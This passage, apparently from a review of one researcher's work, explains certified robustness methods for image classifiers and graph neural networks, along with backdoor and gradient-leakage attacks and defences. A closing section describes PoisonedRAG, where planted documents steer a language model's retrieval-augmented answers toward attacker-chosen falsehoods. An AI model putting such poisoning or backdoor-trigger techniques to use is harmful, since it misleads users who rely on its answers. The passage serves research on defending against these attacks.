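A certificate also can't show that the input was clean. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a successfully altered input can receive a certificate for the wrong answer. A later position paper, *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), argues that talk of "guaranteed" robustness can itself create security risks, because users may expect more than the guarantee covers. It also argues that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes.

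### Several likely labels instead of one

Search engines and image-recognition services often return several likely answers. Jia, Cao, Wang and Gong worked out when the correct label provably stays among the top $k$. They worked with images, so they used Gaussian noise, which shifts every colour value by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. They measured the size of an attack by its $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attack with norm 0.5 can change one value by 0.5, or 10,000 values by 0.005 each.

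For a single answer, the size of attack that the certificate covers was already known:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})-\Phi^{-1}(\overline{p_B})\right)$$

Here $\underline{p_A}$ is the lower bound for the winner, $\overline{p_B}$ is an upper bound for the strongest rival, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.5$ and bounds of 0.9 and 0.1, $R$ is 0.64.

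To push a label out of the top $k$, an attacker must raise $k$ rivals above it at once. The rivals compete for the same probability, so this is harder than raising one. Jia and colleagues showed that the certified radius $R$ for a label $l$ solves

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_l})-\frac{R}{\sigma}\right)=\min_{1\le t\le k}\frac{1}{t}\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\overline{p}_{S_t})+\frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

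The left side is the label's worst-case probability. The right side is an upper bound on the probability of the weakest of the $k$ strongest rivals. $S_t$ contains the $t$ weakest of those rivals, $\overline{p}_{S_t}$ bounds their combined probability, and the weakest member of a group can't exceed the group's average. Suppose a label has a probability of 30% and its rivals have 40% and 20%. It can't be certified as the top label because one rival is more probable, but with $\sigma=0.5$ it provably stays in the top two for changes to the input of up to about 0.08.

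They tested the certificates at a norm of 0.5, with 100,000 noisy copies per image. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, certified accuracy was 46.6% for the top answer, 57.8% for the top three and 62.8% for the top five. On CIFAR10, which has ten labels, it was 45.2% for the top answer, 58.8% for the top two and 67.2% for the top three. Much of the improvement comes from the task being easier when more answers are allowed. On ImageNet, the gaps between the certified figures were similar to the gaps in accuracy without any attack.

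### Backdoors

A backdoor attacker changes both the training data and the input that the model later classifies, so adding noise to that input alone is not enough. Wang, Cao, Jia and Gong therefore treated the whole process, from training a classifier to using it on a test image, as one function that takes in every pixel and label in the training data plus the pixels of the test image. They added noise to all of these, trained a new classifier on each noisy copy of the training data, and took the most frequent answer. The mathematics of the certificate stays the same, but each noisy copy requires a full training run.

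For this reason the experiment was small. They trained 10,000 two-layer networks, each on 100 black-and-white images, to tell handwritten ones from sevens. When an attacker could change a total of two pixels or training labels, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified on 36% of test images. Always answering "one", or always answering "seven", would do better. Two changes are also too few for the attack, which needs at least three even with a one-pixel trigger in one training image: the pixel, the image's label and the same pixel in the test image.

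Wang and colleagues similarly concluded that certification against backdoors is possible in theory but that existing smoothing methods have "limited effectiveness". The paper may have won the best paper award that Wang's online profile lists for a 2020 CVPR workshop, since its date and length fit, but this has not been confirmed.

The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) credits the paper with the first step towards certified defences against backdoors. It also reports that Weber and colleagues confirmed the weakness of applying smoothing directly. In *RAB* (2020), they developed a more general framework and examined which kinds of noise work best. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives joint guarantees for training and test data, but still describes the combination as challenging. Its experiments use handwritten digits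 and CIFAR-10.

### Using certificates to choose targets

In Chicago, Wang used certified robustness to guide attacks. A small certified perturbation size suggests that a node's label is easy to change, which helps an attacker mislabel as many nodes as possible with a limited number of edge changes. Wang, Pang and Dong (2023) added this information to existing attacks on GNNs in *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*.

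Such attacks search for the changes that most increase the GNN's total error over all nodes. They may waste changes on nodes that will not flip. Wang and his co-authors multiply the error at each node $u$ by a weight

$$w(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{aK(u)}}$$

where $K(u)$ is the node's certified perturbation size and $a$ is a setting, normally 1. A node with a certified size of 0 has a weight of 0.5. At a size of 3 the weight is 0.05, and at 5 it is below 0.01, so the search concentrates on the weakest nodes. The attacker recalculates the certified sizes every few steps. This takes 200 noisy copies for an evasion attack. A poisoning attack needs only 20, but the attacker has to train a separate GNN on each.

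The table shows the accuracy of a graph convolutional network on Cora after attacks that could make edge changes numbering up to 20% of the graph's edge count. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Base attack | Type | No weights | Weights from number of links | Weights from certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-PGD | Evasion | 74% | 72% | 70% |
| CE-PGD | Evasion | 71% | 70% | 66% |
| Minmax | Poisoning | 62% | 61% | 55% |
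| MetaTrain | Poisoning | 68% | 66% | 62% |

The certified sizes helped the attacker more than a simple count of links did, and random weights made the attacks less effective than no weights. The gains were moderate, though, and the base attacks caused most of the drop in accuracy, which was 84% without an attack.

None of this breaks a certificate, because the target was an ordinary GNN without smoothing. The attacker calculated the certified sizes privately to find weak points, so keeping a defender's certificates secret would not stop an attacker who has the model and the graph. Wang and his co-authors tried adversarial training as a defense, retraining the GNN on attacked graphs with the correct labels. In one test it raised accuracy under attack from 73% to 76% but lowered accuracy on the unaltered graph from 84% to 73%.

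They describe their work as the first to use certified robustness for an attack, but Cullen, Liu and colleagues had posted *Et Tu Certifications* a month earlier. Its attack targets image classifiers that do have certificates. The attacker uses a certificate to find how much an image must change before its label can change, and skips any smaller alterations. Once the label has changed, the attacker uses certificates for the wrong label to find how far the image can move back towards the original without losing that label. The attack found smaller successful alterations than comparable attacks 74% more often. Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates confidential.

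### Soteria and shared gradients

With Yiran Chen's group at Duke, Wang also worked on a privacy defence for federated learning. The parties in federated learning share gradients, which describe how their data would adjust the model, and an attacker who sees the gradients can sometimes reconstruct the training images. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Defense against Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning from Representation Perspective*, traced the leak to the model's internal description of each image, $r$. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for one image is an error vector multiplied by $r$, so an observer can recover $r$ up to scale. Their defence, later called Soteria, calculates that layer's gradient with selected entries of $r$ set to zero, choosing the entries whose loss should distort a reconstruction most. In tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR10 against two known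 attacks, the reconstruction error was up to 160 times as large as with competing defences, with no loss of accuracy. They also proved a minimum distance between the original and the reconstructed image, assuming that the part of the network before the protected layer is invertible. The proof concerns reconstruction from the altered $r$, but the other layers' gradients remain unprotected. *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* (2021) presents an attack that discards the protected layer's gradient and reconstructs images almost perfectly early in training. An attacker who doesn't know which layer is protected can try each in turn. A second attack, in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (2022), recovered recognisable images at Soteria's strongest setting. In a test on chest X-rays in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*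 (2025), the reconstruction error was 0.034 with Soteria and 0.035 with no defence. The danger may be smaller than early work suggested, since Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, found such reconstruction improbable for modern image models when the server follows the training protocol and only tries to learn from what it receives.

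## Illinois Tech: proving robustness to poisoned data by voting

The certificates from Duke hold only with high probability and need thousands of noisy copies of each input. At Illinois Tech, Wang and his students turned to voting, which needs no random sampling and gives certain guarantees. The idea came from image classification, where Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi divided training images into separate parts, trained one classifier on each part and let the classifiers vote. A poisoned image belongs to one part, so it can change only one vote.

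Graphs are harder to divide because their nodes depend on one another. Wang developed his first voting method for graphs, GNNCert (2024), with Jia, Zaishuo Xia and Han Yang. It could classify whole graphs but not single nodes, and it did not protect against new nodes. AGNNCert, which Li and Wang presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, handles both tasks and covers any mixture of changes to the edges, nodes and features in a trained model's input. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, by Li, Wang, Meng Pang and Yun Dong, introduces PGNNCert, which extends the idea to attacks on training data.

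### Counting the votes

Both methods split a graph into $S$ subgraphs with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any text into a large, random-looking number. In the simpler version, the text is the ID numbers of the two nodes an edge connects. The remainder after dividing the hash by $S$ determines which subgraph gets the edge. This depends only on the edge's own two nodes, so when an attacker adds an edge, all the others stay in the same subgraphs.

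AGNNCert trains one GNN and runs it on every subgraph. PGNNCert trains $S$ GNNs, each on the subgraphs with one particular number, and then splits the test graph in the same way. In both cases each subgraph yields one vote, and the label with the most votes wins. The certified perturbation size is

$$P=\lfloor n_a-n_b-\mathbb{I}(y_a>y_b)\rfloor/2$$

Here $y_a$ is the winning label, with $n_a$ votes, and $y_b$ is the runner-up, with $n_b$. Ties go to the label that comes first in a fixed order. The term $\mathbb{I}(y_a>y_b)$ is 1 if the winner comes after the runner-up in that order, and 0 otherwise. Attackers can only make a whole number of changes, so $P$ is rounded down.

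Suppose a fake-account detector uses 50 subgraphs, and the vote on an account is 38 for "fake" and 12 for "genuine". If "fake" comes first in the order, $P$ is $26/2=13$. Changing a vote from "fake" to "genuine" narrows the gap by two, so 13 changes can produce a 25 to 25 tie, which "fake" wins. A fourteenth could reverse the verdict. If "genuine" came first, it would win the tie, so $P$ would be 12.

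### Splitting by edges or by nodes

An added or deleted edge affects one subgraph, so it can alter at most one vote. A new node can alter more. Suppose an attacker poisons this detector's training data by adding an account with 20 links. The hash function can scatter those links over 20 subgraphs. The new account has no links in the other 30, so it doesn't affect other accounts there, because a GNN passes information only along links. But it could still alter 20 votes, which is more than 13, so the guarantee no longer holds.

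The node-based split avoids this. It treats each link as two one-way links and puts all of an account's outgoing links into one subgraph, chosen only by the account's number. The new account can therefore send information to others in just one subgraph and can only receive it in the rest. The account counts as one change whether it has 20 links or 20,000, and the guarantee covers 13 such accounts.

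This protection has a drawback in PGNNCert when the task is to label single nodes. A changed link between two existing accounts counts twice, because its two directions may fall into different subgraphs and alter two of the trained GNNs, so a $P$ of 13 covers only six changed links. AGNNCert counts such a link once, since at most one of the two directions can affect the vote on any one account.

Both splits depend on the nodes' ID numbers, so the guarantee holds only if an attacker can't renumber the graph. Li and Wang acknowledge that this is a problem for tools that compare two pieces of software, because editing the code can change many node numbers at once.

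### What the certificates cover

Li and Wang report that AGNNCert certifies about 70% of nodes at a perturbation size of 200 and about 60% of whole graphs at size 10. The Duke certificates covered 49% of documents in Cora at size 15. Issuing certificates is also much faster with voting than with smoothing. On the PubMed citation graph, AGNNCert took under a minute, while Bi-RS, a smoothing method that defends against injected nodes, took almost 17 hours.

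The figure of 200 is less impressive than it looks, because the certified accuracy mostly measures how well the GNN classifies documents without using the graph. A method with $S$ votes can never certify more than $S/2$ changes, even if the vote is unanimous, so a size of 200 requires at least 400 subgraphs. The citation graph Cora-ML has 8,416 edges, so each subgraph contains all 2,995 documents but only about 21 edges. A document with six links has none in at least 394 of the 400 subgraphs. In those, the GNN has only the document's own features to use, and AGNNCert runs the same GNN every time, so the votes are identical and the overall vote is almost unanimous by construction.

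PGNNCert's headline limits also come from the number of subgraphs. The paper reports that the method tolerates up to 25 changes when labelling nodes and up to 30 when labelling graphs, which are half of the default numbers of subgraphs, 50 and 60. These limits don't show how many predictions can withstand that many changes. The table shows certified accuracy on PROTEINS when the attacker changes edges in the training graphs. Bagging is an earlier voting method by Jia, Cao and Gong.

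| Changed edges | Bagging | PGNNCert, edge split | PGNNCert, node split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.6% | 74.4% | 77.8% |
| 5 | 20.5% | 51.8% | 47.4% |
| 10 | 0% | 26.0% | 10.2% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PGNNCert clearly improves on Bagging. But PROTEINS, like MUTAG, has only two labels, so always predicting the more common one would guarantee at least 50% accuracy. At ten edges, both versions are far below that.

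The bound may overstate the damage that actual attacks do. Li, Wang and their co-authors ran Metattack, a well-known poisoning method, against the node-based version on Cora-ML with 60 subgraphs. Accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.1% after 40 changes, which is more changes than any certificate with 60 votes could cover. But Metattack was not designed to defeat voting, so an attack designed for that purpose might do more damage.

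The defence also slows training and reduces accuracy. PGNNCert trains $S$ models instead of one, though they can train in parallel. AGNNCert trains a single model, but on all the subgraphs as well as the original data. On a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products with 80 subgraphs, one pass through the training data took 287 seconds instead of 3.2, and accuracy fell from 72% to 68%.

The PGNNCert paper describes the method's effect on accuracy as marginal, which is fair for most of its tests. But on AIDS, a collection of chemical compounds, a graph convolutional network's accuracy fell from 99% to 88% with the edge-based split and to 96% with the node-based split. On another collection of compounds, every combination of model and split lost six or seven percentage points.

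### A network that ignores edges

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to PGNNCert in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. They compare it with a plain neural network that classifies each node from its features alone. Changing the edges cannot affect this network, so a certificate against edge changes is useful only if it does better than this network.

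Gosch and colleagues reran PGNNCert's published code with 60 subgraphs and found that its certified accuracy for nodes was below the plain network's accuracy on every dataset they tried. They call its certificates against edge changes vacuous. They tested only the node-based split because, they say, the two splits perform similarly against such changes. The size of the gap may depend on how each side trains its models. The PGNNCert paper reported 83% to 85% accuracy on PubMed without an attack, while the plain network in Gosch and colleagues' main experiments scored 73%. The objection also concerns only the results for single nodes, not those for whole graphs.

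The underlying problem is sparsity. Levine and Feizi's method could divide the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into 1,000 parts and still certify half of its predictions against 392 changed labels. With Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues found that the subgraphs had almost no connections left beyond about 50 parts. Their remedy is to let each part rebuild some of what it has lost:

1. Train a GNN on the few edges in one subgraph and use it to guess the label of every node.
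2. Add edges between nodes that the GNN most confidently places in the same class.
3. Train a second GNN on the denser graph and let it vote.

Each part does this without seeing the others, so an altered edge still affects only one vote. With 800 parts, voting was about 76% accurate on Cora-ML without an attack, compared with 74% for the plain network, and its certified accuracy declined more slowly than with simple splitting.

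The method also covers poisoned labels, which PGNNCert's threat model excludes. All of PGNNCert's $S$ models learn from the full set of training labels, so one wrong label goes into the training of every model. For the same reason, its guarantee for nodes excludes an attacker who adds fake accounts labelled "genuine" to the training data. Gosch and colleagues instead divide the labels among the parts. With 80 parts on Cora-ML, each part has only about ten labels, and the vote is right only about 40% of the time. They therefore spread the known labels along the edges, much as Wang's early fake-account detectors did, and retrain on the most confident guesses, which restores accuracy to about 80%.

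Like those detectors, the method needs homophily. In tests on artificial graphs, it began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class. Adding edges was also too slow for a citation graph with 169,000 papers.

When PGNNCert labels single nodes, it keeps every node, with its features, in every subgraph, so Gosch and colleagues conclude that its guarantee against changed features holds only when it labels whole graphs. AGNNCert has a similar weakness. Its proof covers how a changed node affects *other* nodes, but the node being classified also appears in every subgraph. A fake account that rewrites its own profile could therefore change all the votes on itself, although the method counts this as a single change under the node-based split.

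### A backdoor planted by several parties

AGNNCert assumes that the model is clean. Li and Wang warn that a poisoned or backdoored model could narrow the gap between the top two labels and weaken the certificate. Wang had already applied voting to backdoored models in *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which won the CCS prize. The paper first presents a stronger attack on federated learning, then a defence against it.

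The attack works on models that classify whole graphs. The trigger is a small group of connected nodes. Earlier attackers chose its position and shape at random, but Yang and colleagues train a second neural network, the generator, to design a trigger for each graph. The generator scores each node's importance from its edges and features, places the trigger on the most important nodes, and then sets the trigger's own edges and features. Each dishonest party trains its copy of the shared model on the altered graphs, which carry the attacker's label, then improves the generator so that the model gives that label more reliably, and repeats both steps. Different parties learn different triggers, and the attacker combines them when using the backdoor.

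Most tests had 40 parties, and the dishonest 20% altered half of their own training graphs. The version of the attack that also learns the trigger's size succeeded on 86% to 99% of test graphs, depending on the dataset, and averaged 91%. The earlier attack with random triggers succeeded on 40% to 63%. Accuracy on unaltered graphs fell by at most two percentage points, so an honest party would have little reason for suspicion. Yang and colleagues put the trigger into all the test graphs, apparently including those whose correct label was already the attacker's target, which would raise the success rates of both attacks.

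Further training on clean graphs did little to remove the backdoor when the trigger was small. But with five-node triggers and 30% of the parties dishonest, it reduced the attack's success rate to between 60% and 77%.

The defence leaves the backdoor in the model and works when the model is used. It splits each incoming graph into 30 pieces by default, runs the backdoored model on every piece and takes a vote. Unlike AGNNCert, it divides the features as well as the edges. Each node's features appear in one piece and are set to zero in the others, so changing a node's features can alter only one vote. The certified size follows from the same bound as before. A four-node trigger can change at most six edges and the features of four nodes, so a guarantee of size 10 covers it, whatever its shape or position.

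On BITCOIN, one of the six datasets, the defence certified 44% of clean test graphs at size 13 with 30 pieces and 58% with 50 pieces. The undefended model was 73% accurate before any attack. Yang and colleagues report that certified accuracy at size 20 was close to normal accuracy in some cases, but far below it on MUTAG and PROTEINS. Training the model on pieces of the honest parties' graphs improved the certificates for small, sparse graphs but weakened them for large, dense ones.

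They also report a "certified backdoor accuracy" of 0 on every dataset, meaning that the vote rejected the attacker's label on all the test graphs they took from successful attacks. The split breaks up the trigger, so most pieces contain too little of it to activate the backdoor. At least 92% of the graphs that the model had classified correctly before the attack got their correct label back.

That zero is a strong test result, but calling it "certified" overstates it. It was measured only on triggers from this particular generator, which had not learned to make triggers that survive being split. Against an attacker who designs triggers with the vote in mind, the relevant protection is the guarantee for clean graphs, which covers only some of those graphs.

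### Poisoned documents

Wang has also worked on poisoning the documents that a language model looks up. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of texts for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), from Jia's group, lists Wei Zou, Runpeng Geng, Wang and Jia as authors, in that order. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds texts that the search will find and that lead the model to give that answer. With five such texts per question in a collection of millions, the attack succeeded 90% of the time against the language models of the time. The team tried several defences and found them insufficient. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) identifies a limit on the attack, which works only if the retrieved passages include more poisoned texts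 than texts with the correct answer. The paper proposes CorruptRAG as a more practical attack. *RevPRAG* (2024) is a defence that looks for signs of poisoning in the language model's internal activity while it answers.
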